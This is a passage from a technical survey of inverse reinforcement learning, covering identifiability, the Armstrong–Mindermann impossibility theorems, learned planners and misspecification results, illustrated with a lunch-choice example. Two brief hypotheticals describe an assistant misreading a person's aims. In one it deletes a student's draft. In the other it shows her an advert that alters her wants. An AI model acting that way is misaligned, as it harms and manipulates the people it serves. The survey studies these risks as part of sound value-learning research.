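| In turn at first, then most informative | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| In turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| The same one every time | 18.18 | 24.36 |

On the evenly varied list, almost all of the improvement came from using several environments rather than from choosing them carefully. Careful choice mattered more when some environments were nearly redundant. The version without a first phase did best, although the proof doesn't cover it.

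In a further test with 100 mazes, that version did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any of the goals. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. The experts in these tests were simulations that followed the assumed model exactly. Villin and colleagues also show that if the expert departs from the model, for example because the assumed β is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is.

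### Decisions under uncertainty

A perfect maximiser who has to decide without knowing all the facts can reveal more than a ranking without moving to a new environment. For example, the chance of rain at which Hanna started to carry her umbrella showed how much carrying it bothered her. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell worked out how many such decisions an observer needs.

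Their main example is a doctor in an emergency department who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one costs c, and failing to treat someone who is costs 1 − c. Treatment has the lower expected cost when the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so the observer only has to find the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. To estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to see

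log(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases close to the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If the tests always gave a definite answer, a doctor with c = 0.1 and one with c = 0.9 would treat exactly the same patients, and no number of decisions would distinguish them.

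The result also covers some systematic errors. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignores the other tests. If the observer knows this, he can recalculate the probabilities from those two measurements and needs a similar number of decisions. If he doesn't know which tests the doctor ignores, he may still be able to work out both those tests and c, provided a further technical condition holds, but the number of decisions he needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

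Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows how likely each diagnosis is given the evidence, and that the doctor minimises expected loss among the rules she considers. They study separate decisions between two options, so potential shaping doesn't arise. Their method infers how someone weighs two kinds of mistake, but it wouldn't show whether Hanna eats salad for the taste or for the energy.

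### Agents who abandon their plans

So far the agent has discounted the future exponentially, at the same rate the observer uses when applying the reward. Evans and colleagues' agents discounted hyperbolically, and an assistant might try to help them follow the plans they would make without that bias. Skalse and Abate (2025) ask whether the agents' behaviour reveals enough for an assistant to do this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

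In Skalse and Abate's example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits has a reward of 30. At any point before exercising, the agent can go home for a reward of 0. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive agent buys the membership and doesn't use it, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* agent, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

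For Naive and Sophisticated agents who choose by the logit rule, they prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, provided that every task ends within a fixed number of steps. The modified form again lowers the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount. But this ambiguity now matters even if the environment stays the same, as a second reward function for the gym shows:

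| | Buy | Exercise | Benefits | Go home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Likes having a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A Naive agent with either reward function values buying the membership at 1 and exercising at −1. With β = 1, she buys it 73 per cent of the time and, if she buys it, exercises 27 per cent of the time. Without discounting, she would be better off exercising under the first reward function (a total of 13 instead of −1) but going home under the second (1 instead of 0). An assistant meant to correct her impatience therefore couldn't determine from her choices whether to send her to the gym.

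Skalse and Abate prove that this problem can arise in any task that ends within a fixed number of steps and gives the agent some influence over where she goes next, unless the assistant's discount factor for one step equals the agent's. The observer can know k, β and the agent's type exactly and still be unable to tell what she would do without the bias.

Changing the options can help here too. Suppose the gym also offers a membership that obliges her to exercise, and she has to choose one of the two memberships. If the Naive agent wants to be fit, she expects to exercise either way, so she picks the binding membership half the time. If she only likes being a member, she picks it 38 per cent of the time.

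## Whether goals can be separated from an unknown planner, 2015 to 2019

Even an observer who knows exactly how a person chooses may be unable to tell what she wants. Usually the observer doesn't know how she chooses either, and has to infer both from the same behaviour. In 2015 Christiano posed a version of this problem in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem*, because real observers have much less data and computing power, but he considered it far from solved.

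The table lets the observer predict everything the person does, but it doesn't mark which actions are mistakes. Christiano accepts that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains such as driving from A to B, where people behave almost rationally, but he doubts it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He expects that fully describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be about as hard as fully describing human behaviour. Cognitive science might produce such a description, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, it is probably something like reproductive success, which few people would want an assistant to maximise for them.

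### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) formalised this worry as theorems in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is her whole decision procedure, including its biases. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

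Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p maps R to π. The one-line proof defines p to return π for every input, so p(R) = π whatever R is.

Watching someone in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity that remains when the observer knows the planner, such as potential shaping. It doesn't help here, because π can already include what she would do in every environment. Bayesian inference doesn't help by itself either. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is

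P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

and the observer can't calculate it without a prior probability P(p) for every planner. Evans and colleagues could infer biases together with preferences because their prior allowed only a few kinds of planner.

### Three bad explanations of ten lunches

Suppose Hanna bought her doughnuts on days 3, 7 and 10 and salads on the other seven days. If the state includes the number of the day, her ten lunches form a fixed policy with no randomness in it. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction then gives three compatible pairs, which they call *degenerate*:

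| Planner | Reward for the lunch she bought | Reward for the other lunch | What an assistant would conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent: returns these ten lunches for any reward function | 0 | 0 | Any lunch will do |
| Greedy: picks the lunch with the higher immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Repeat her lunches exactly |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lunch with the lower immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Buy the other lunch every day |

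Under the greedy pair, every doughnut was exactly what she wanted that day. Under the anti-greedy pair, all ten lunches were mistakes, so an assistant using it would buy her seven doughnuts and three salads. Under a more sensible pair, Hanna might prefer salad but give in when the doughnuts are next to the till, as they were on days 3, 7 and 10. All four pairs predict her lunches perfectly.

An assistant might instead try to limit the damage in case it has the wrong reward function. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy. Suppose each lunch is worth between 0 and 1 to Hanna, so the worst possible regret over ten lunches is 10. If the assistant buys n salads and 10 − n doughnuts, its regret is 10 − n when salads are worth 1 and doughnuts 0, and n when those values are swapped. The two regrets add up to 10, so at least one must be 5 or more.

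The general proof uses the same trick. For any reward function R with values between 0 and 1, there is a reversed function 1 − R. Whatever the assistant does, its totals under the two add up to the number of steps, so it can't do well under both. Therefore, for any policy π,

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′,R} Reg(π′, R).

Any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Tossing a coin for each of Hanna's lunches keeps the expected regret to 5 or less. So if the assistant assumes nothing about her planner, it can't use her receipts to get a better guarantee than the coin provides.

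Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had proved this bound for a robot whose reward signal might be faulty. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, human behaviour replaces the faulty signal. A NIPS reviewer (2018), commenting on an earlier draft, thought this adaptation added little and recommended putting more emphasis on the paper's discussion of simplicity. That seems right, because the bound relies on implausible planners, such as one that always picks the worst option, and the obvious response is to treat simpler explanations as more probable.

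### Why simplicity may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program in a chosen programming language that produces a given output. Their argument has four steps.

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes only a short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
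2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, the reward function returns 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and the planner is a loop that looks for the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest pairs there are.
3. Any pair (p, R) has an opposite, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that reverses the sign of its input before doing what p does. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer.
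4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

Thinking in terms of costs makes the third step easier to believe. Control engineers describe a helmsman by a cost function and a planner that minimises it, which takes no more code than a reward function and a planner that maximises it. The two programs could be almost identical, and an observer who mistook the costs for rewards would conclude that the helmsman wants to be off course. Under the opposite of the sensible pair, Hanna prefers doughnuts and resists them only when they are far from the till.

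Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps for any language in which basic operations, such as negating a function or finding a maximum, are short. The fourth is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. One is that a reasonable pair has to include the size of every bias. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person would have to include such differences. Another argument is that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about a puzzle after hearing an argument. A particular division into wants and biases therefore seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann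 also point out that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

These arguments are weaker than the proofs. A reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, if Hanna's brain contains something like wants and a procedure for pursuing them. In that case the shortest program for her behaviour would already contain the reasonable pair, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they are built on top of it. Even a slight difference in length can matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a program's probability, so a pair that needs ten more bits is about a thousand times less probable. The proofs show that bad pairs are *near* the minimum complexity, which isn't enough to make an observer choose one. The reviewer similarly complained that the constants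 in the draft's theorems might be large.

But a ten-bit advantage would be an unreliable basis for deciding what someone wants. It could depend on whether the language has a shorter command for maximising or for minimising, and observing more behaviour would not increase it, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour.

A further objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which nobody believes. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and the counterpart of the indifferent planner would be a law stating that exactly these events happen. However, physicists can test their laws by predicting the results of new experiments. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what Hanna would do in every experiment, but still doesn't know which of her actions were mistakes.

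### Attempts to escape

The choice of programming language is a weak point, because someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their informal theorem is false in such a language. An object's complexities in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but that length has no upper limit, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Still, designing a language that favours the reasonable pair wouldn't help an observer much, since he would already have to know the pair.

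Penalising slow programs doesn't help either. The greedy pair looks slow, because the planner has to run Hanna's policy once for each possible action to find which one earns the reward. But the indifferent pair takes no longer to run than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a way to speed up the greedy pair by letting the planner read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy one in the rest.

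A prior on planners taken from psychology is more promising, because it can make the indifferent and anti-greedy planners very improbable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that people add up rewards over a limited number of steps, citing experiments in which models with limited planning fitted choices better than a model that plans to the end. The theorem does not apply here, because it only concerns observers who assume nothing about planners beyond simplicity. But to measure how far ahead someone plans, psychologists must assume they know what she is planning for, usually the points or money on offer, so the prior already includes assumptions about what people want.

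A prior could also come from theories of *resource rationality*, which explain biases as a good use of limited time and computing power. If we knew which environment human minds had adapted to and how much time and computing power thinking takes, we could work out which planner would do best. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that this approach treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. That objection is strongest when the theory must also supply the goals. An observer could use the theory only to predict which shortcuts people take, but would still need some idea of what the shortcuts are for.

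Asking Hanna what she wants seems better than any of these, but formally her answers are just more behaviour to interpret. If she says that she regrets the doughnuts, a learner that assumes the anti-greedy planner can treat this as another mistake and conclude that she wanted to say the opposite. Everitt and colleagues note that their impossibility result extends to learning values from stories or human evaluations, because without further assumptions a learner can't distinguish accurate evidence from systematically wrong evidence. People's reports about their own values also vary with details as trivial as the order of the questions. But an observer who assumes that people usually mean what they say can learn a great deal from speech, and this assumption is much easier to defend than most of those behind IRL.

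Looking inside the planner might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he will. The two reward functions are opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would still have to know that a variable named "probability of winning" really represents that, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled.

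### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions* about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. The theorems apply to human observers too, yet people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. For example, almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias, and hardly anyone thinks that people value paying more for chocolate when their social security number ends in high digits.

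A normative assumption can be short even if the preferences it identifies are complicated. Suppose Hanna says on the mornings after days 3, 7 and 10 that she wishes she had bought a salad. An observer who assumes that she is sincere, and that a choice someone regrets the next day was a mistake, can reject all three degenerate pairs. Someone who thinks her regret is misplaced guilt would reject the second assumption, and observing what she buys for lunch can't show which of them is right.

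The choice of assumptions matters more when the assistant can influence the person. Suppose an advert would make Hanna buy a doughnut every day. In one compatible pair, she is rational throughout and the advert changes what she wants. In another, she still wants salad and the advert overrides her planning. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant may have a reason to show her the advert even if it considers the first pair very unlikely, as long as her new wants would be easy enough to satisfy.

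### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues at Berkeley (2019) asked how few assumptions would be enough in practice. They gave the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. But an algorithm that attributed her behaviour to impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again. Since nobody has a full list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with a neural network.

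"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (2019) assumes throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough to identify what the person wants, because someone who maximises R and someone who minimises −R both plan consistently and behave identically. The paper therefore tests two further assumptions separately: that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, and that the person's planner is close to optimal.

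Their network, a *value iteration network*, imitates a standard method for finding the best route on a grid. In each round, it calculates the value of moving from every square to each of its neighbours, then keeps the value of the best move. The network takes a map and a reward for each square and returns a policy. Because it is differentiable, the researchers can calculate how a small change in any weight or any square's reward would affect how closely the policy matches the observed behaviour. They can therefore adjust the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both at once.

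If the rewards behind 7,000 policies are known, the algorithm trains the planner on those policies, then freezes the planner and infers the rewards behind 1,000 others. If no rewards are known, it first trains the planner to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal agents. It then infers rewards for the 8,000 observed policies, and finally adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour better.

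These experiments used simulated people on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. There were six kinds: an optimal agent, Naive and Sophisticated hyperbolic discounters like those of Evans and colleagues, an agent that planned only a few steps ahead, and agents that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind had a version that always took the action it calculated to be best and a noisy version that followed the logit rule. The scores below are the reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

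| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal choice | Network assumes logit rule | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner started near optimal | Exact planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Optimal, noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
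| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner did better than assuming either of the two standard models. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the planner. Their evidence is the optimal agent, for which an exact planning calculation scored 98.1 per cent and the learned planners about ten points less. The exact planner also scored higher for the other five noise-free agents, although it did not account for their biases. But it did very badly for some of the noisy agents, and over all twelve agents it did much worse than the learned planners. On these results, exact planning is better only if the observer already knows that the person makes few random errors.

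The most striking result came from leaving out the second assumption. When the researchers trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, yet this version was the best at predicting what the agent would do after the walls had moved. These are the figures for the optimal agent:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Reward obtained |
| --- | --- | --- |
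| Planner and rewards learned from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Planner started near optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

Ties between equally good actions lowered all the accuracy figures. Of these four methods, the one that predicted most accurately had the useless rewards, as we would expect from Christiano's argument.

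In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah explained how informal some of the assumptions were. He couldn't formally define what it means to plan "in the same way" in different environments. In the code, it meant using a single neural network for all of them and relying on such networks' tendency to learn simple functions. Starting the network near optimal was just the first approach he tried. Filan pointed out that the strength of the assumption that the planner is near optimal depends on details such as training time, and Shah agreed that an explicit penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would probably be easier to control.

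By then Shah had also become more sympathetic to the logit rule. He thought it met the two main requirements for a usable model reasonably well, though he acknowledged that it handled systematic errors poorly.

### Learning from people whose goals are known

More recent work has achieved much better results by relying more on known rewards. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what an agent wants from how it plans. They train a network on many examples of behaviour paired with the true reward function, so that it learns to predict the reward function directly from behaviour without modelling the planner. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this method scored close to the maximum for all twelve kinds of agent.

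Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it somewhere. In the demonstrations, the arm only gestured towards the goal, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress. They prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the average that a Bayesian observer would reach if the observer knew how behaviour and rewards were related.

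The method needs many examples. The gesture experiment used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true rewards. In a related test where the demonstrations circled around the wrong place, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labels each reduced the score from 78 per cent to 2 per cent. The method also needs the same kind of behaviour in training and in use. If the network learned from people who reach towards what they want, it would infer the wrong goal from someone who points at what she wants removed.

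The researchers can look up a simulated robot's true rewards, but someone would have to decide what Hanna's are. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility and would rather win than not. Rawat and Rust mention economists who set a tennis server's reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, which lets them infer the server's beliefs from the serves. These assumptions are reasonable for lotteries and tennis, but Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task, so learning how someone errs at tennis may not help an observer interpret her choice of lunch.

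## What happens when the choice model is wrong, 2017 to 2026

A model can predict behaviour well and still get preferences wrong. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on the hundredth. An algorithm that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An algorithm that has identified her goal but makes small errors about how she plans might predict only 98, so a researcher who compares the two on accuracy will choose the wrong one. The mistake shows only when conditions change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, she will take it, but the first algorithm predicts that she will carry on with the boring task.

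Even if an observer learns the planner from data, some mismatch with the real person will remain. The harm depends on the kind of mismatch as well as its size.

### Wrong scale and wrong sign

Suppose Hanna's β is 1 and salad is better for her than a doughnut by 0.85, so she buys salad at seven lunches out of ten. An observer who uses the logit rule with the wrong β will misjudge the size of the gap but still conclude that she prefers salad.

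The smell of warm doughnuts can reverse that conclusion. If it makes Hanna choose as if doughnuts were 1.69 better for her than they are, the odds of her choosing salad over a doughnut become exp(0.85 − 1.69), or about 3 to 7. An observer who doesn't know about the smell will conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

| The observer's mistake | Hanna's ten lunches | Inferred gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 salads, 3 doughnuts | 0.85 |
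| Assumes β = 2 | 7 salads, 3 doughnuts | 0.42 |
| Assumes β = ½ | 7 salads, 3 doughnuts | 1.69 |
| Ignores a temptation of 0.44 | 6 salads, 4 doughnuts | 0.41 |
| Ignores a temptation of 1.69 | 3 salads, 7 doughnuts | −0.85 |

Adjusting β can't correct the last row, because dividing −0.85 by any positive number leaves it negative. An assistant that relied on that estimate would order doughnuts every day, whereas one that had only β wrong would order the right lunch. But a wrong β puts the utilities on the wrong scale, which matters when the assistant has to weigh lunch against something else. If salad costs a euro more, and other evidence shows that a euro is worth 0.6 to Hanna, a gap of 0.85 justifies the expense and a gap of 0.42 doesn't.

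Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinating writer who has nine days to finish a paper. The work lowers her utility by 1, and the reward for finishing falls slightly with each day's delay, so an agent who made no errors would write the paper on the first day or never. She leaves it until the last possible day. One model assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise, and another also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days, the first model gave a very high probability that the paper was worth less to her than the work. When she wrote it, the estimate returned almost to its starting point, because the model could fit her whole record only by treating her choices as very noisy. The second model never gave a high probability that she didn't care about the paper.

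### Which mistakes each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes the standard behavioural models can tolerate. The observer assumes that the agent follows a model f, but she really follows g. If her reward function is R, he sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ with f(R′) = g(R). The model f is *robust to misspecification with g* if four conditions hold:

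1. Whenever f(R′) = g(R), the inferred R′ is equivalent to the true R.
2. The inferred reward would also be equivalent to the true one if the agent really followed f.
3. f can produce every policy that g can, so the observer never sees behaviour that his model rules out.
4. f and g are different.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, while the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Their theorems assume finitely many states and actions and, in effect, unlimited data. The results in this table also assume that the observer knows γ and the transition probabilities.

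| Assumed model | Mistakes that leave the optimal policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann (logit rule with ordinary Q-values) | Any other rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest | Wrong β only |
| Causal entropy (soft Bellman equation) | Some, but with no simple description | Wrong β only |

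The optimality model fails even when the agent never makes a mistake. If two actions are equally good and she always takes the first, an observer who expects her to use both will infer that the second is worse.

The Boltzmann model tolerates much more, because the exact shape of the noise doesn't affect which action looks best, as long as the best action is still chosen most often. But the observer can still rank the other actions wrongly, which matters when the best one is unavailable. Suppose salad is worth 2 to Hanna, soup 1 and a doughnut 0, and the smell adds 1.5 to the doughnut's appeal. With β = 1, she buys salad 51 per cent of the time, doughnuts 31 per cent and soup 19 per cent. The observer correctly infers that salad is her favourite, but he also infers that she prefers doughnuts to soup, so when salad sells out, his assistant will order a doughnut. If the smell added more than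 2, Hanna would buy doughnuts most often, which the theorem doesn't cover, and he would get her favourite wrong as well.

The causal entropy model is less tolerant, because it can make an inferior action the most likely one. In the example of three routes from A to B, routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A and route 3 has its own. Suppose a driver follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and finds routes 1 and 2 better than route 3 by 0.3. He takes the shared road 57 per cent of the time. Under the soft Bellman equation, even an indifferent driver would take it 67 per cent of the time. An observer who uses that equation will therefore wrongly conclude that the driver finds route 3 better by 0.39.

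### Small mistakes with large effects

The 2023 theorems count two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so they can't distinguish a small error from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between reward functions instead, in three steps:

1. For each reward function, find the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Size here is the square root of the sum of the squared rewards.
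2. Rescale both results to size 1.
3. Take half the distance between them.

The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5. Any error in β gives a distance of 0, because the second step removes differences of scale.

One theorem shows that two observed policies can be as similar as we like even though the rewards behind them are a distance of 1 apart. For example, if salad is worth 10.01 to Hanna and a doughnut 10, she buys salad 50.25 per cent of the time, and if the values are swapped, she buys it 49.75 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the behavioural model is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in rewards makes only a tiny change in behaviour, and that the observer considers every reward function of some fixed size.

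This result is less serious than it sounds, because Hanna barely cares which lunch she gets. An assistant that chose the wrong one would lower her utility by 0.01 per lunch. The distance is large because the rescaling magnifies her tiny preference. The theorem doesn't cover an observer who can rule out near-indifference.

The theorems about γ and the transition probabilities are more troubling. They apply to all three standard models and allow any reward function. Any error the observer makes about γ, however small, can leave the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, unless the agent's actions don't affect where she goes next. The same is true of any error about the transition probabilities.

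Suppose a woman can go straight home after work, for a reward of 0, or swim in a cold lake first. The swim gives her −9.2 when she gets in and 10 a step later, when she feels wonderful. Her γ is 0.95, so the swim is worth −9.2 + 9.5 = 0.3, and with β = 1 she swims 57 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 needs two rewards that satisfy

first + 0.9 × second = 0.3.

If he knows that the second reward is 10, he infers −8.7 for the first, which is a small error. If he knows neither reward, 9.3 followed by −10 fits equally well, which would mean she loves cold water and feels terrible afterwards. With her real γ of 0.95, those rewards would make the swim worth −0.2, so she should go home.

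An assistant that planned with the same wrong γ at the same lake would still recommend the swim, because the error in the inferred rewards cancels the error in γ. The errors may no longer cancel if someone corrects γ or uses the inferred rewards in another setting.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with transition probabilities using a slippery grid, where an agent who tries to go right may slide diagonally. They construct two reward functions that agree on the average reward for every attempted move on this grid. Without the slipping, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left. An observer who watches the agent slide but believes the grid isn't slippery can't tell which reward function the agent has.

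These results depend on letting the observer consider strange rewards. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out that if only one move in the problem carries a reward, γ doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong γ does no harm. But an observer who restricts the possible rewards has to be sure that the true one is still among them.

### Errors that stay in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they too began with a negative result. They measure the error in the behavioural model by its *KL divergence* from the person's real choice probabilities. This is the average, over her choices, of the logarithm of the real probability divided by the assumed one. If Hanna buys salad 30 per cent of the time and the model gives 70 per cent, the divergence is

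0.3 × ln(0.3/0.7) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.34.

Hong and colleagues proved that when actions are continuous, a model can have an arbitrarily small divergence for every state and reward, yet lead to an error of more than half the largest possible (in squared distance). In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ measures how much she likes high numbers. Her θ is close to 0, but she enormously overrates a tiny interval around 1, and she picks 1. An observer who sees only this choice infers that θ is close to 1. Because the interval is so narrow, the real and assumed probabilities almost agree, and she would rarely pick a number in it. A longer record would therefore show that she likes low numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions the observer happened to see.

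Their positive result is that, averaged over possible datasets,

squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

It requires that a single value of θ fits best under the true model, and that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards by at least c everywhere under both the true and the assumed model. With unlimited data, if the best-fitting θ is a distance r from the true one, this curvature means that moving from the true θ to the best-fitting one improves the average log-likelihood by at least cr²/2. The improvement can't exceed the divergence, because no model can fit better than the true probabilities do. Therefore r² is at most (2/c) × divergence.

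The curvature condition roughly means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The bound limits the size of the error but does not guarantee that the estimate has the right sign. Suppose the observer knows that θ, the gap between Hanna's salad and doughnut, lies between −2 and 2. The logit curve then has a curvature of at least 0.105. For the temptation of 1.69, the argument above allows an error of up to 2.5. The actual error of 1.69 is within that bound, but the observer still concludes that she prefers doughnuts.

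Hong and colleagues also give an upper bound on the divergence caused by a wrong γ. The bound shrinks in proportion to the error in γ, but it can be too large to be useful. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a γ of 0.98 mistaken for 0.97, it is 500. In the grids they tested, θ had to lie between 1 and 4, so the squared error in θ could not exceed 9 anyway.

Their experiments are better evidence that errors can stay moderate. On three grids of eight by four squares, simulated agents could go to a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer square worth 1, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. Some agents underestimated this risk and others were too impatient. An observer who assumed noisy but unbiased choice had to infer the value of the goal, and the error in the inferred value grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The researchers found the same pattern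 in a moon-landing game, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. It held both for agents with mistaken beliefs about the lander's physics and for agents who hadn't finished learning to fly.

They then recorded ten people playing a version of the game and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the assumed model from a near-optimal pilot to this human policy, the error in the inferred position fell, and a small mismatch never caused a very large error. The test was favourable because each change moved the assumed model directly towards the correct one. A psychologist who adds a plausible bias to a model cannot be sure that it brings the model closer to the correct one.

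### Why the theorems don't conflict

Skalse and Abate ask whether any reward function could lead the observer badly astray. Hong and colleagues assume that a single value of θ fits best, and in their experiments the observer had to infer only one number. In the swimmer's case, such an observer would already know one of the two rewards, so he couldn't confuse a swimmer who loves the feeling afterwards with one who loves cold water. The guarantees of Villin and colleagues also weaken only in proportion to the mismatch, and they too depend on restricting the possible rewards.

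The two groups also measure errors differently, as Hanna's lunches show:

| True gap | Inferred gap | Squared error | Distance between rewards | Cost per lunch of ordering the wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | −0.85 | 2.87 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.01 |

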